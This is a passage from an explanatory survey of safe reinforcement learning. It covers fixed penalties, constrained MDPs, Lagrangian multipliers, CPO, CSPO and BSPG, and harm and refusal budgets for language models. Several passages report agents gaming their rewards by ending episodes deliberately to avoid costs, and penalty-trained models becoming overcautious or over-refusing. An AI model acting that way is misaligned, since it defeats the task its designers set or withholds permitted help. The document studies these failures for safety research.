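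Thomas and colleagues built the formula into an algorithm, SMBPO (safe model-based policy optimization), that recalculates C during training from the lowest and highest rewards seen so far. They tested it with γ = 0.99 and H = 10 on four simulated robots: a hopper, a half-cheetah, an ant and a humanoid. SMBPO achieved similar or better returns than several methods that learn without a predictive model, with a fraction of their violations. A version with C = 0 learned about as efficiently but had more violations.

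When the researchers set C by hand, larger values substantially reduced violations but slowed the growth in reward. Above the threshold, the best policy is the same for every C, so the formula does not predict this difference. It arises during learning, while the agent is still finding out which movements end in a fall. The guarantee is also weaker in practice, because the proof for learned models assumes that the agent plans for the worst of several predictions, whereas the working algorithm averages them. Planning for the worst made the agent too cautious to explore.

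### Where the rewards are matters too

In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) study a single penalty applied at the moment of failure. They assume no randomness and a limit on how long failure can take once it is unavoidable. They prove that above some finite penalty, every optimal policy avoids failure wherever possible and achieves as much return as the best policy that never fails. Raising the penalty further does not change this optimum. An agent that never fails never receives it, so as the penalty grows, the values of safe states stay the same while the values of states where failure is unavoidable fall without limit.

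In the simplest example, a robot crossing a shelf loses 1 unit of reward per unit of time on the shelf and gains 1 per unit of time while falling. The crossing takes five time units, after which the losses stop. With a discounting time scale of one unit, a penalty of about 4.4 for hitting the floor keeps the robot on the shelf if the fall lasts one unit, but the penalty has to be about 295 if the fall lasts five. Making the agent more far-sighted reduces the penalty needed only up to a point, because the agent also gives more weight to the losses on the shelf.

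The penalty needed can depend heavily on the reward. In one example, a simulated satellite with a thruster fails if it comes within a distance of 1 of the planet or drifts beyond 15, and the aim is to hold it at 10. If the reward is 1 only when the satellite is at rest at that distance, any penalty above zero is enough. If the reward is 1 whenever the distance is between 9 and 11, regardless of speed, the necessary penalty rises to 111. Massiani and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.6, so the largest possible return is 2.5, and the penalty is more than forty times that.

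The generous reward is a problem because a satellite moving too fast to be saved still collects it while passing through the rewarded states. Negative rewards in safe states have a similar effect. When the designers instead gave negative rewards for high speed and thruster use, the necessary penalty was 136. Removing rewards from doomed states can therefore help more than increasing the penalty. Penalising the failure earlier also helps. In the shelf example, a penalty for crossing the edge instead of hitting the floor would remove the delay.

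The proof does not apply when a neural network represents the policy or its values, as in nearly all current work. It relies on lowering the values of doomed states without changing those of safe states. This is possible in a table because each state has its own entry. A network uses the same weights for all states, so training it to give doomed states low values may also lower the values of safe ones. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty is still enough with a network. The results with SMBPO show that penalties can help neural networks avoid violations, but they do not answer this question.

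### When no policy is perfectly safe

With random transitions, there may be no policy that never fails. On Geibel and Wysotzki's grid, for example, every policy sometimes fails and incurs the penalty. A larger penalty then does affect the optimum, because it favours lower risk however much return is lost. Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to harm performance under these conditions.

Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension of their formula. They call an action p-safe if the agent can follow it with a policy that fails with probability below p, and they assume that every other action leads to a violation within H steps with probability at least q. A large enough penalty then rules out the riskier actions only if

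qγ^H > p

The reason is that a safe action may also bring the penalty, with a probability of up to p, and perhaps at once. Raising C therefore lowers the value of both kinds of action, and it has to do so faster for the unsafe ones. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99, H = 10, p = 0.1 and q = 0.5, the formula requires a C of about 1.56 per step, roughly fifteen times the figure without randomness. According to the appendix, q may also be no greater than p, in which case no penalty would satisfy the condition. The formula is therefore useful only if there is a clear gap between low-risk and high-risk actions, but real environments often have a continuous range of risk.

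Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, a paper on safe learning from rewards alone, change the goal instead. They count a policy as safe if no other policy has a lower probability of failure, however high that probability is. Their penalty for ending in an unsafe state is

(R_max − R_min) × D / K

Here D, the diameter, is the largest expected number of steps before an episode ends. K, the controllability, measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. Each pair of policies has a state in which their chances of ending safely differ most, and K is the smallest of these differences over all pairs. A riskier policy can gain at most about (R_max − R_min) × D in other rewards, and it raises the probability of failure by at least K in some state, so this penalty removes the incentive to take the extra risk. With rewards between −1 and 0, a diameter of 20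 and a controllability of 0.1, the penalty is 200.

In some tasks the most rewarding route is already the safest, so the paper's converse claim, that any smaller penalty produces an unsafe policy, cannot hold in general. Using K is also impractical in a large environment, where some pair of policies will have almost the same risk, which makes K tiny and the penalty huge. The working algorithm leaves K out and sets the penalty from the gap between the lowest and highest values the agent has estimated so far.

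On a small grid with lava, the algorithm learned a larger penalty as the agent's moves became more random. Failures also became more frequent, because the agent started next to the lava. On a simulated robot whose episodes ended at the first collision, the algorithm had a much lower failure rate than an ordinary learner and two methods with cost limits, but its returns were lower.

A designer may accept a small risk of failure in exchange for a better result, rather than minimise the probability of failure. In an example from Massiani and colleagues, an agent can stay safe for no reward or take an action that earns 1 and leads to failure at the next step. The permitted risk allows it to take that action with a probability of about 10%. With a discount factor of 0.1, the failing action is worth 1 − 0.1 × penalty, so the agent always fails if the penalty is below 10 and never fails if it is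 above 10. At exactly 10, every probability of failing has the same score, including 100%, so no penalty singles out the policy the designer wants.

### What a fixed penalty can select

The delivery robot example has the same limitation, even though it involves no tolerance for failure, because its danger zone only carries a cost. Suppose each step in the forklift yard reduces the reward by λ. A route's expected score is then its return minus λ times its mean episode cost. Route A scores 6, route B scores 8 − 2λ and route C scores 10 − λ.

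| λ | Route A | Route B | Route C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 8 | 10 | C |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 8 | C |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 6 | A and C |
| 6 | 6 | −4 | 4 | A |

Route C scores highest when λ is below 4, and route A scores highest when it is above 4. Route B never scores highest, because C has a higher return and a lower mean cost. A designer who prefers B's two steps in the yard on every trip to C's occasional stay of twenty cannot express that preference by choosing λ.

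Suppose the site also had a fourth route, with a return of 7 and a mean cost of 0.5. It would be the best of the four for a manager who allows at most half a step in the yard per trip. But no penalty selects it, because its score of 7 − 0.5λ beats route A's only if λ is below 2 and route C's only if λ is above 6. On a graph of return against cost, this route lies below the straight line between A and C.

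*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), which argues for constraints in place of fixed penalties, gives the general rule. A fixed weighted sum can reach only the trade-offs on the convex envelope of the curve, the line a string would follow if stretched over the curve's outermost points. The paper's example is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x below some limit ε. The correct answer is the x at which sin x equals ε. If sin x is instead given a penalty weight c, then as c passes 1 the minimum jumps from π/2, where the limit is broken, to 0, where sin x is lower than it needs to be. Finding out in advance whether a problem has trade-offs that no fixed penalty can reach requires knowing the trade-off curve near the limit, which means solving the constrained problem first.

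Changing what triggers the penalty can partly solve this problem. In *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2024) penalise only episodes whose total cost exceeds a limit, and the penalty then applies to the whole total. The agent needs access to the cost it has incurred so far, so they add that to the state. If the limit for the delivery robot is five steps per trip, route B incurs no penalty and scores 8, while route C still scores 10 − λ, so route B is the best choice for any λ above 2.

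The same rule can work with a smaller penalty. In an example by Jiang and colleagues, two paths earn 8 at a cost of 5, and a third earns 3 at a cost of 3, with a cost limit of 4. An ordinary penalty has to exceed 2.5 before the third path scores best, because it applies to that path too. A penalty that applies only to paths over the limit has to exceed 1. However, the agent then has to learn about a larger state, and the designer still has to choose λ.

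### How penalties go wrong in training

If the penalty is too large, an agent may stop doing its task. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on eight standard simulated tasks with 25 fixed values of the penalty weight λ between 0.1 and 10. In one task, a robot must reach a series of goals without entering hazards. The λ they chose for a cost limit of 25 gave a return of 23.8 at a cost of 25.5. The λ for a limit of 10 brought the cost down to 8.5, but the return fell to 5.8. In a task with buttons to press, reducing the cost from 14.1 to 11.4 cut the return from 3.8 to 0.3. But in a third task, which involved moving in a circle, the robot kept a return of 43 at a cost below 4.

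The cost curve alone makes this failure look like a success, because it falls early and stays low. The return, however, settles near the level of a robot that hardly moves, and in tasks without early endings the episodes run to the time limit. The size of penalty that causes this varies widely between tasks. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a sweep of penalties from 0.3 to 1,000 on five tasks. The largest tested penalty up to which agents kept more than 75% of their unpenalised return was 1 in a simple grid task, 10 in two robot tasks and 30 in two others.

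An agent may also learn to fail deliberately, because failure ends the episode and prevents further costs. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tests for learning algorithms, includes one with three states. The agent can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out, or go to the third and end the episode. If every step has a reward of −1, the best policy is to end the episode immediately. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) describes the same effect in a simulated pendulum, where ending episodes early created a false optimum in which the pendulum left the permitted region and so avoided further costs.

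The penalty for failing must therefore exceed the losses the agent avoids by failing. In the formula of Thomas and colleagues, with γ = 0.99 and H = 10, the total penalty has to exceed 10.6 if rewards lie between 0 and 1, but 110.6 if they lie between −1 and 0. The two ranges are equally wide, but in the second case an agent that stays safe may face up to 100 in discounted losses.

When an agent learns to end episodes early instead of succeeding, its training curves show shorter episodes and a falling success rate. Both measures are needed because a robot that reaches its goal faster also has shorter episodes. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), a study of agents that learn their rewards from demonstrations, found that negative rewards worked well in tasks where an episode could end early only through success. In a task with several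 possible endings, negative rewards gave shorter episodes than neutral rewards but fewer successes. With rewards that were always positive, agents ran every episode to the time limit and never learned the task. Adding a bonus for staying alive, a common remedy for early endings, can therefore produce an agent that survives without completing its task.

Very large penalties also distort the estimates from which the agent learns. Ordinary returns are at most 10, but with the penalty of 1,930 from the earlier table, a 1% error in the value of a failed state is about 19, nearly twice the largest possible return. Rare penalties also make the data noisy. On route C at λ = 4, the penalty for a trip is either 0 or 80. A batch of 20 trips contains no penalised trips 36% of the time, and the average score is then 10. One penalised trip lowers the average to 6, and two lower it to 2, so the robot's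 estimate of whether C is better than A may change from batch to batch.

*CSPO* (2026), a paper on constrained policy optimisation, notes that large penalty coefficients can increase the variance of training gradients and make the agent overly cautious. In the lava grid of Nangue Tasse and colleagues, large penalties slowed learning, while small ones produced unsafe policies whose episodes ended early. Such problems should appear as spikes in value-estimation error whenever a failure enters the training data, and as returns that fluctuate or differ widely between repeated runs.

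Massiani and colleagues expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice, even though larger ones are just as good in theory. Finding it usually takes repeated training. Ramirez and colleagues, for example, required at least half of a neural network's parameters to be zero, and needed seven complete training runs to find a penalty that brought the network within one percentage point of that target. They also object that a penalty makes it easy to relax a requirement without anyone noticing, because lowering a coefficient looks like routine tuning. If the manager of the delivery site limits the robot to half a step per trip in the yard, anybody can check whether it complies, but a λ of 3 does not specify a limit to check.

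## Limiting the expected number of visits

The manager of the delivery site wants the robot to spend at most half a step per trip in the forklift yard, and a fixed penalty does not state that limit. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, does. It keeps costs separate from the reward and sets a budget d for their expected total. The agent's task is to

maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

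where J(π) is the expected return of the policy π and J_c(π) is its expected total cost. A policy that stays within the budget is feasible. If there are several kinds of danger, each can have its own cost and its own budget. Kushwaha and colleagues trace the model to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman and describe it as the prevailing framework in safe reinforcement learning.

Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) note in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the total cost can be a discounted sum or an average per step. If the cost is 1 in dangerous states and 0 elsewhere, both versions limit the share of time the agent spends in danger. On trips of 100 steps, a budget of 0.5 allows an average of at most 0.5% of steps in the yard. With a discount factor γ and a budget d, the largest permitted share is (1−γ)d.

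### Solving for visits instead of actions

Return and cost depend on the policy in a complicated way, because changing one action changes which states the agent reaches later. They depend on the occupancy measure in a very simple way, as weighted sums. If the transition probabilities are known, a designer can therefore treat the shares x(s,a) themselves as the unknowns and solve a linear program:

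maximise Σ x(s,a) r(s,a)

subject to Σ x(s,a) c(s,a) ≤ (1−γ)d

Σ_a x(s,a) = (1−γ) p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s|s′,a′) x(s′,a′), for every state s

x(s,a) ≥ 0

The third line is the flow constraint, which excludes patterns of visits that no policy could produce. Its left side is the share of time spent in state s. On the right, p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s, and 1−γ is the weight of the first step. The last term adds up arrivals in s from the previous step. Each pair (s′,a′) contributes its own share multiplied by the probability P(s|s′,a′) that it leads to s, discounted by γ because the arrival comes one step later.

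The shares in the factory machine example satisfy this equation. If the policy replaces worn machines, γ = 0.9 and the machine starts in the good state, the equation gives the good state a share of 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.6897 + 0.3103) = 0.6897, as before. The machine never starts worn, so the worn state's share is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6897 = 0.3103.

The solution also gives the policy, in which the agent in state s takes action a with probability x(s,a) divided by the total share of s. For episodes of fixed length, *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate set of shares for each time step. This removes the discount factor, and the share arriving in a state at one step equals the share sent there from the previous step.

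For a robot on a 100 × 100 grid with four actions, the linear program has 40,000 unknowns, which a computer can handle easily. But a machine with ten joints and 100 positions for each has 10²⁰ states, too many to solve for directly, and the designer usually does not know the transition probabilities. The linear program is therefore most useful for showing what an optimal solution looks like.

### Why the best policy may have to randomise

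Suppose the factory allows a discounted total of two steps with a worn machine, which is a share of 0.2. The replacing policy exceeds this limit, with a share of 0.3103. The only deterministic policy within the limit replaces the machine at every step and has a return of −5. Solving the linear program gives a better policy, which keeps a good machine with probability 5/9, replaces it otherwise, and always replaces a worn one. This policy uses exactly the permitted share and has a return of 1.67.

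Kushwaha and colleagues attribute randomised optimal policies to the need to meet several constraints at once, but in the machine example a single constraint is enough. Mixing two policies mixes their returns and costs in the same proportion, so the achievable points on a graph of return against cost form a convex region whose corners are deterministic policies. The budget is a vertical line through this region, and the best feasible point is where the line meets the upper edge, usually between two corners.

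The same happens with the delivery robot. At d = 0.5, route A is the only feasible route if the robot must always take the same one. But the robot can toss a coin before each trip and take route A or route C:

return = ½ × 6 + ½ × 10 = 8, cost = ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5

This mixture also beats the fourth route, which no penalty could select and which had a return of 7 at the same cost. But the mixture meets the budget only on average over the coin toss. When the coin selects route C, the expected cost is 1, twice the limit. About one trip in forty still includes 20 steps among the forklifts.

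### Turning the budget into an adjustable price

Most algorithms for large problems work with the Lagrangian, which combines the return and the constraint:

L(π,λ) = J(π) − λ( J_c(π) − d )

The multiplier λ is zero or positive. For a fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so maximising L is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc. Unlike with a fixed penalty, the algorithm adjusts λ until the cost matches the budget.

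Let g(λ) be the largest value of L over all policies. A feasible policy has J_c(π) ≤ d, so its return is at most its value of L. For every λ, g(λ) is therefore an upper bound on the return of any feasible policy. The dual problem is to find the λ that minimises this bound. For the delivery robot with d = 0.5, the values of L are as follows.

| λ | Route A, 6 + 0.5λ | Route B, 8 − 1.5λ | Route C, 10 − 0.5λ | g(λ) |
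|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 9 | −1 | 7 | 9 |

The lowest bound is 8, at λ = 4, and the coin-tossing policy achieves that return. The difference between the lowest bound and the best feasible return, called the duality gap, is therefore zero. If the robot could not randomise, its best feasible return would be 6 and the gap would be 2.

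To find λ, the algorithm trains a policy on r − λc, measures its mean cost and updates the multiplier:

λ ← max( 0, λ + η( J_c(π) − d ) )

Here η is a step size. The penalty rises when the agent exceeds the visit limit and falls when the agent is below it, but never drops below zero. Training then resumes with the new penalty. In practice, algorithms usually take only a few training steps between penalty updates.

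Suppose λ starts at 0 and η is 0.6. The robot takes route C, which exceeds the budget by 0.5, so λ rises by 0.3 per round. After 14 rounds λ reaches 4.2, and the robot switches to route A. That leaves 0.5 of the budget unused, so λ falls to 3.9 and the robot returns to C, alternating between the two routes from then on. The average over many rounds approaches half A and half C, but an engineer who stops training and keeps the latest policy gets either A, with a return of 6, or C, with a cost of twice the budget.

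Smaller steps do not solve this, because at exactly λ = 4, routes A and C and every mixture of them have the same penalised score, so knowing the right penalty is not enough to determine the right policy. One remedy is to save policies from different rounds and pick one at random for each trip. Averaging the weights of two neural networks is not equivalent, because the resulting network can behave unlike either. Li, Shu and colleagues instead average the occupancy measures and compute a policy from the average, which is practical when the states can be listed.

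### What a zero duality gap leaves open

Paternain and colleagues prove that the gap is zero for any CMDP with bounded rewards and at least one policy whose cost is strictly below the budget. This is not obvious, because the problem is not convex in the policy. The proof assumes that the agent can choose any policy, including randomised ones. The result does not cover a budget of zero, because costs cannot be negative and so no policy can have a cost below zero.

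A neural network can represent only some policies. Paternain and colleagues assume that for any policy there is a setting of the network whose action probabilities differ from it by at most ε in total in every state. The optimal dual value then falls short of the true optimum by at most

(B + λ*) ε / (1−γ)

where B is the largest possible reward per step and λ* is the sum of the multipliers for a slightly tighter version of the problem. With B = 1, λ* = 4, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 5, compared with a largest possible return of 100. A more flexible network reduces ε and therefore the bound.

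Training may not find a good policy even if the network can represent one. To prove that their algorithm converges, Paternain and colleagues therefore also assume that each round of training finds a policy whose penalised score is within some β of the best. They consider this reasonable because such algorithms perform well in practice, but nobody can check it for a large network. Even if the assumption holds, the result concerns only the value of the dual problem. The last policy may still be infeasible, as the robot's alternation shows, and so may the earlier ones.

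### How the main algorithms fail

Achiam and colleagues published constrained policy optimization (CPO) in 2017. It is designed to keep the policy within its cost limit at every update. CPO predicts how a policy change will affect cost using advantages, which measure how much more or less an action costs than the policy's average from the same state. An exact prediction would require knowing which states the new policy will visit, so CPO uses the old policy's states instead. It also approximates the cost as a linear function of the network's weights and allows only small changes, within a trust region where the approximation should be accurate.

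If CPO's approximation of the cost is inaccurate, the new policy may exceed the budget even though the calculation found it feasible. In the tests reported in *CSPO*, which used a budget of 25, CPO averaged a cost of 33.3 on a task in which a simulated car presses buttons. The paper's review of earlier methods also mentions the computation required for each update. Later methods change one part of the procedure. Projection-based CPO first improves the reward and then moves the policy back towards the feasible set, while C-TRPO reshapes the trust region so that it contains only safe policies.

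The Lagrangian version of PPO is simpler. Li and colleagues used it to train policies on costs learned from human preferences. They compute separate advantages for reward and cost and train on A_reward − λA_cost. The same method works with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that also rewards the agent for varying its actions. The usual failure is oscillation. The multiplier λ rises only after violations have accumulated, so the agent keeps exceeding the budget while λ is still low. By the time the cost has come down, λ is too high, and the agent stays overcautious until λ falls again. Noisy cost estimates make this worse. If the robot's batch of 20 trips on route C happens to include no visits to the yard, λ falls even though the policy is over budget.

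Control engineers have long used PID controllers, whose output has proportional, integral and derivative terms, to deal with such delays. The ordinary multiplier is an integral term because it adds up past violations. PID-Lagrangian methods add a term proportional to the present violation, which disappears as soon as the violation does, and a derivative term that responds to how fast the cost is rising. In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) object that this adds settings to tune, has no theoretical guarantee and often does no better than the ordinary update. In the *CSPO* tests, the PID version of PPO had a slightly higher return than the ordinary Lagrangian version on a running task with a simulated ant, at a cost just over the budget. On a task with goals to reach, its return was 6.4, compared with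 21.8 for the ordinary version.

CSPO itself, published in 2026, adds an immediate correction when the policy is over budget. It is based on the shortest change to the network's weights that would bring the cost back to the limit. If the cost is a linear function of the weights, the length of that change is the size of the violation divided by the slope of the cost. A violation of 10 calls for a step of 2 where the slope is 5, but only 0.5 where the slope is 20. CSPO aims for a fraction α of this distance, which in effect raises the multiplier from λ to

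λ + α × violation / slope²

The extra term is zero when the policy is feasible, so it does not change the solutions of the original problem. In the ant task, the policy took 3.6 training epochs on average to return to the budget where the slope was shallow and 5.3 where it was steep. On nine tasks, CSPO generally matched or beat the earlier methods while staying within the budget, but several earlier methods had higher returns on the simulated half-cheetah. CSPO used α = 0.85 for running tasks and 0.3 for navigation. It depends on an accurate estimate of the slope, which is hard to get if costs are rare.

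### An optimal policy spends the whole budget

In the robot and machine examples, the best policy used all of the permitted cost. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that every optimal feasible policy in a finite CMDP has a cost of exactly d, the budget, when the constraint binds, meaning that every policy with the highest possible return exceeds the budget.

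Suppose an optimal feasible policy had a cost below d. A policy with the highest unconstrained return must have a higher return, so mixing in any amount of it raises the return. If that amount is small enough, the cost stays within d, so the original policy was not optimal. For example, a robot that takes route C on 30% of its trips has a return of 7.2 and a cost of 0.3, and it can improve its return by taking C more often until the cost reaches 0.5.

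This is what a designer wants for a battery or a fuel tank. But if the cost stands for injuries, an ideal optimiser will cause the permitted number of them whenever that increases the reward, however slightly. If route C had a return of 6.01 instead of 10, the best policy at d = 0.5 would still take it on half of all trips. Over a hundred trips, the robot would spend about 50 steps among the forklifts to gain 0.5 in total return.

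A designer who regards d as a last resort should therefore not expect the trained agent to stay well below it. The designer can combine the budget with a fixed penalty in the reward. If each step in the yard also reduces the reward by 5, route C scores 5 and route A scores 6, so the robot stays out of the yard. If the penalty is 3, C scores 7 and the robot takes it as often as the budget allows. The penalty sets how much extra reward a dangerous step must bring before the agent will take it, while the budget limits how many such steps it may take.

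Fan and colleagues aim for the limit because of this theorem. Their algorithm, BSPG, splits each update into two parts. The first improves the reward in a direction that, to a first approximation, leaves the cost unchanged. The second moves the cost towards d, lowering it if the policy is over budget and raising it if the policy is under. Suppose the reward rises fastest in the direction (3, 4) and the cost in the direction (0, 2). Removing the component that changes the cost leaves (3, 0) as the first part. If the second part has strength 1, BSPG adds (0, 2) when the policy is 2 under budget, giving an update of (3, 2), and subtracts (0, 2) when it is 2 over, giving (3, −2).

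In one simulated navigation task, BSPG earned the highest reward of the three methods tested. Its cost was near the limit, while the costs of the other two were well below it. The cost under BSPG provably converges to the limit d from either side if gradients are exact and the cost always responds to some change in the weights.

But the convergence proof does not require the constraint to bind. If the best policy without a limit were already safe, the second part of the update would still push the cost up to d. The same can happen during training, even when the extra cost brings no reward. In the example, if the reward direction were (3, 0) and the policy's cost were 2 below the limit, the update would again be (3, 2), and the added 2 would only increase the cost. This is equivalent to using a negative multiplier, which rewards the agent for entering dangerous states. Fan and colleagues acknowledge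 that their multiplier need not be positive before convergence. This may be acceptable for a resource such as energy, but it is a poor fit for costs that represent harm.

### Budgets for harmful answers

Developers of language models use the same mathematics to balance helpfulness against harm. The policy is the language model, and an episode is its answer to a prompt. Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2023), a version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. It then trains the language model to maximise the first score subject to a limit on the second, using a Lagrange multiplier to enforce the limit.

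A learned cost has no natural unit, so a limit on it can be hard to interpret. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses limits of −4 for a Llama model and 0.8 for a Qwen model, because the Llama model's expected cost was already low. In another of its tests, the multiplier rose sharply as the limit approached −4.5, and at −5 the problem had no solution for the base model. A rapidly rising multiplier can therefore be a sign that a limit is nearly impossible to meet.

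Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, avoid the problem of units by using costs of 0 or 1, so that each budget is the permitted rate of some behaviour. They use GRPO, a training method that samples several answers to the same prompt and scores each against the group, normally by subtracting the group's average score and dividing by its standard deviation. They found that adding the reward and penalties together before this step interferes with the multipliers, because changing one multiplier changes the standard deviation and therefore the weight of every other term. They instead standardise the reward and each cost separately and then combine them.

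Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, applied this to a vision-language model with about two billion parameters. The budgets allowed the model to give harmful help on up to 10% of harmful requests and to refuse up to 10% of harmless ones. A separate four-billion-parameter model, which Han did not train for the task, estimated the probability that an answer was harmful or that it was a refusal. These estimates were the costs, and each cost had its own multiplier, which Han updated after every training step with η = 0.5. Training used 120 harmful and 200 harmless prompts and lasted 80 steps.

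The interference was extreme when the reward depended on harm. For a harmful request, the combined score of an answer with harm probability p is 1 − (1+λ)p. Two answers with p = 0.1 and p = 0.5 score 0.9 and 0.5 at λ = 0, and 0.5 and −1.5 at λ = 4. Standardisation converts both pairs to +1 and −1, so the multiplier has no effect on training. In runs with this fault, the harm multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7 without reducing harm.

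The cost model caused a different failure. It ranked answers by harmfulness well, but on harmless training requests it estimated an average refusal probability of 18% when the true rate was 2%. The estimate exceeded the 10% budget, so the refusal multiplier kept rising and pushed the model being trained to refuse less, although it already refused very little. Han shows that when a multiplier settles between its bounds, the true rate equals the budget minus the cost model's average overestimate. If the cost model underestimated harm by 5 percentage points, a budget of 10% would allow a true rate of 15%.

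Han corrected the estimates with a function fitted to labelled answers. The function preserves the order of the estimates but brings their average close to the true rate. The table gives means over three training runs. A separate language model judged the answers to 1,037 new adversarial prompts and 100 new harmless ones.

| Training | Harmful answers | Refusals of harmless requests | Final multipliers, harm / refusal |
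|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO, no budget | 8.9% | 1.3% | – |
| Budgets with uncorrected costs | 7.6% | 2.7% | 2.10 / 2.42 |
| Budgets with corrected costs | 4.8% | 4.0% | 1.92 / 0.00 |

The corrected version was less harmful than ordinary GRPO in every run. On a larger set of 400 harmless queries, it refused at most 2%. The judge had also labelled the answers used for the correction, which might have favoured this method. But in a related set-up, a correction based on another judge's labels gave similar results, with 6.6% harmful answers compared with 6.1% using the original judge's labels.

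In one corrected run that Han examined in detail, the harm rate near the end of training was 3.2%, well below the budget. This is consistent with the theorem of Fan and colleagues. Han's reward already favours harmless answers to harmful requests, so maximising it does not generally push the harm rate up to the budget, and 80 steps may also be too few for the multiplier to settle. A model that meets the budget in training can still exceed it elsewhere. On HADES, an unfamiliar set of attacks that hide harmful intent in images, the corrected method reduced harmful answers from 28.9% to 12.8%, which is still above 10%.

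### Limits that apply in every state

An expected budget d permits violations as long as they are rare enough on average. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) observe in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* that when d is set close to zero, the agent often stops improving or exceeds the limit anyway, because an episode may have thousands of steps and it is hard to tell which action caused a violation.

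A designer can instead limit the expected cost at each time step. The method of Li, Shu and colleagues handles both these limits and limits on the total. They prove that, with high probability, every policy the agent runs while learning meets the limits, provided it starts with a policy it knows to be strictly safe and knows that policy's costs. The agent does this by using high estimates for costs it is unsure of. If it knows neither such a policy nor its costs, it violates the limits at times, but the total violation does not keep growing with the number of episodes. Because each limit applies to an average over all the states the agent might be in at that step, a robot can still enter the yard on most trips if its visits are spread thinly over the steps.

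A stricter approach limits the expected future cost from every state the agent visits. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues require

Q_c(s,a) ≤ δ

where Q_c(s,a) is the expected discounted cost from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. On the delivery site, half A and half C would no longer qualify. On a bad trip, the robot reaches the edge of the yard with about 20 costly steps ahead of it, and the 39 good trips out of 40 do not offset them. Route B fails in the same way, which leaves only route A.

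The researchers used δ = 0.1. At γ = 0.99, this limit excludes any action that is certain to lead to a violation within 229 steps, because the discounted cost would exceed 0.1. But it permits an action with a 10% chance of a single violation right away, so the limit is weaker in a random environment.

Methods for enforcing such limits have different drawbacks. Some replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, which may not be the best safe action. Others switch to a recovery policy, which tends to be overcautious and may work against the main policy, leaving the agent stuck at the edge of the safe region. Training with penalties or multipliers does not strictly enforce the limit. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues combine training with correction. Their policy network proposes an action and, if the action's predicted cost is over the limit, the method makes up to 20 small adjustments to reduce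 it.

A Lagrangian method that enforces a limit in every state needs a multiplier for each state. A single multiplier makes the penalty for danger the same everywhere, and Zhang, Yang and colleagues argue that this leaves the agent too cautious in safe regions and not cautious enough near hazards. A neural network can estimate a separate multiplier λ(s) for each state, but it tends to make oscillation worse. Raising the penalty at a hazard may also raise it in safe states nearby, and the network may lose the penalty it learned for a hazard that the agent no longer visits.

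Their algorithm, SAC-ALaM, adds a penalty on the square of the violation, which takes effect before the multiplier has caught up. It also calculates a target multiplier for each sampled state,

max( 0, λ(s) + ρF(s) )

where F(s) is the expected future cost and ρ is the strength of the added penalty. The network then learns to predict these targets. On eight simulated tasks, SAC-ALaM oscillated less than an earlier multiplier network and had the best overall balance of return and cost. When the simulated robot moved faster, the learned price rose in a wider area around each obstacle, as it should, because the robot needs more room to brake. The tests allowed a future cost of 0.1 instead of zero. The convergence proof assumes that cost is a convex function of the policy, which is not true in general, and the argument from occupancy measures that closes the duality gap for ordinary CMDPs does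 not carry over easily. If a state is already doomed, F(s) stays positive whatever the agent does, and its target keeps growing.

Reachability methods define a function h that is positive in unsafe states, and calculate the highest value it will reach from the present state instead of adding up costs. The car in the earlier braking example needs 40 metres to stop. If h is zero at the pedestrian's position and rises by 1 for every metre beyond it, a car that brakes from 50 metres away has a highest future value of −10 and is safe. From 30 metres away, the highest future value is +10, so the car is already in an irrecoverable state even though h is still −30. Kushwaha and colleagues cite work by Fisac and colleagues that used this approach to keep quadrotor drones within their permitted states. The calculation needs a model of how the machine moves, and becomes difficult with many state variables.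 It also doesn't distinguish a brief violation from a long one with the same highest value.

Lyapunov methods keep the expected budget but turn it into a condition that the agent can check in each state. They assign every state an allowance L(s), with L at most d at the start, and require each action to satisfy

c(s,a) + γ E[ L(s′) ] ≤ L(s)

where s′ is the next state. The present cost and the expected allowance for the future must together fit into the present allowance. Applying the inequality repeatedly along an episode shows that the expected total cost is at most L at the start, and therefore at most d. The agent can then reject an action without waiting for the episode's total. But the condition still contains an average over next states. Without discounting, a delivery robot with an allowance of 0.5 may take an action with a 2.5% chance of leading to a state whose allowance is 20,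 because 0.025 × 20 = 0.5. It can therefore still spend 20 steps among the forklifts on one trip in forty.

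## Limiting the cost of the worst episodes

A limit on expected cost constrains only the average, so single episodes can exceed it. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example in which an agent takes two steps per episode. At each step it can move, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or stay, for no reward and no cost. The limit on expected cost is 1.95. If the agent moves with probability 0.9 at each step, its expected cost is 1.8, which is within the limit. But in 81% of episodes it moves twice and incurs a cost of 2, which is above the limit.

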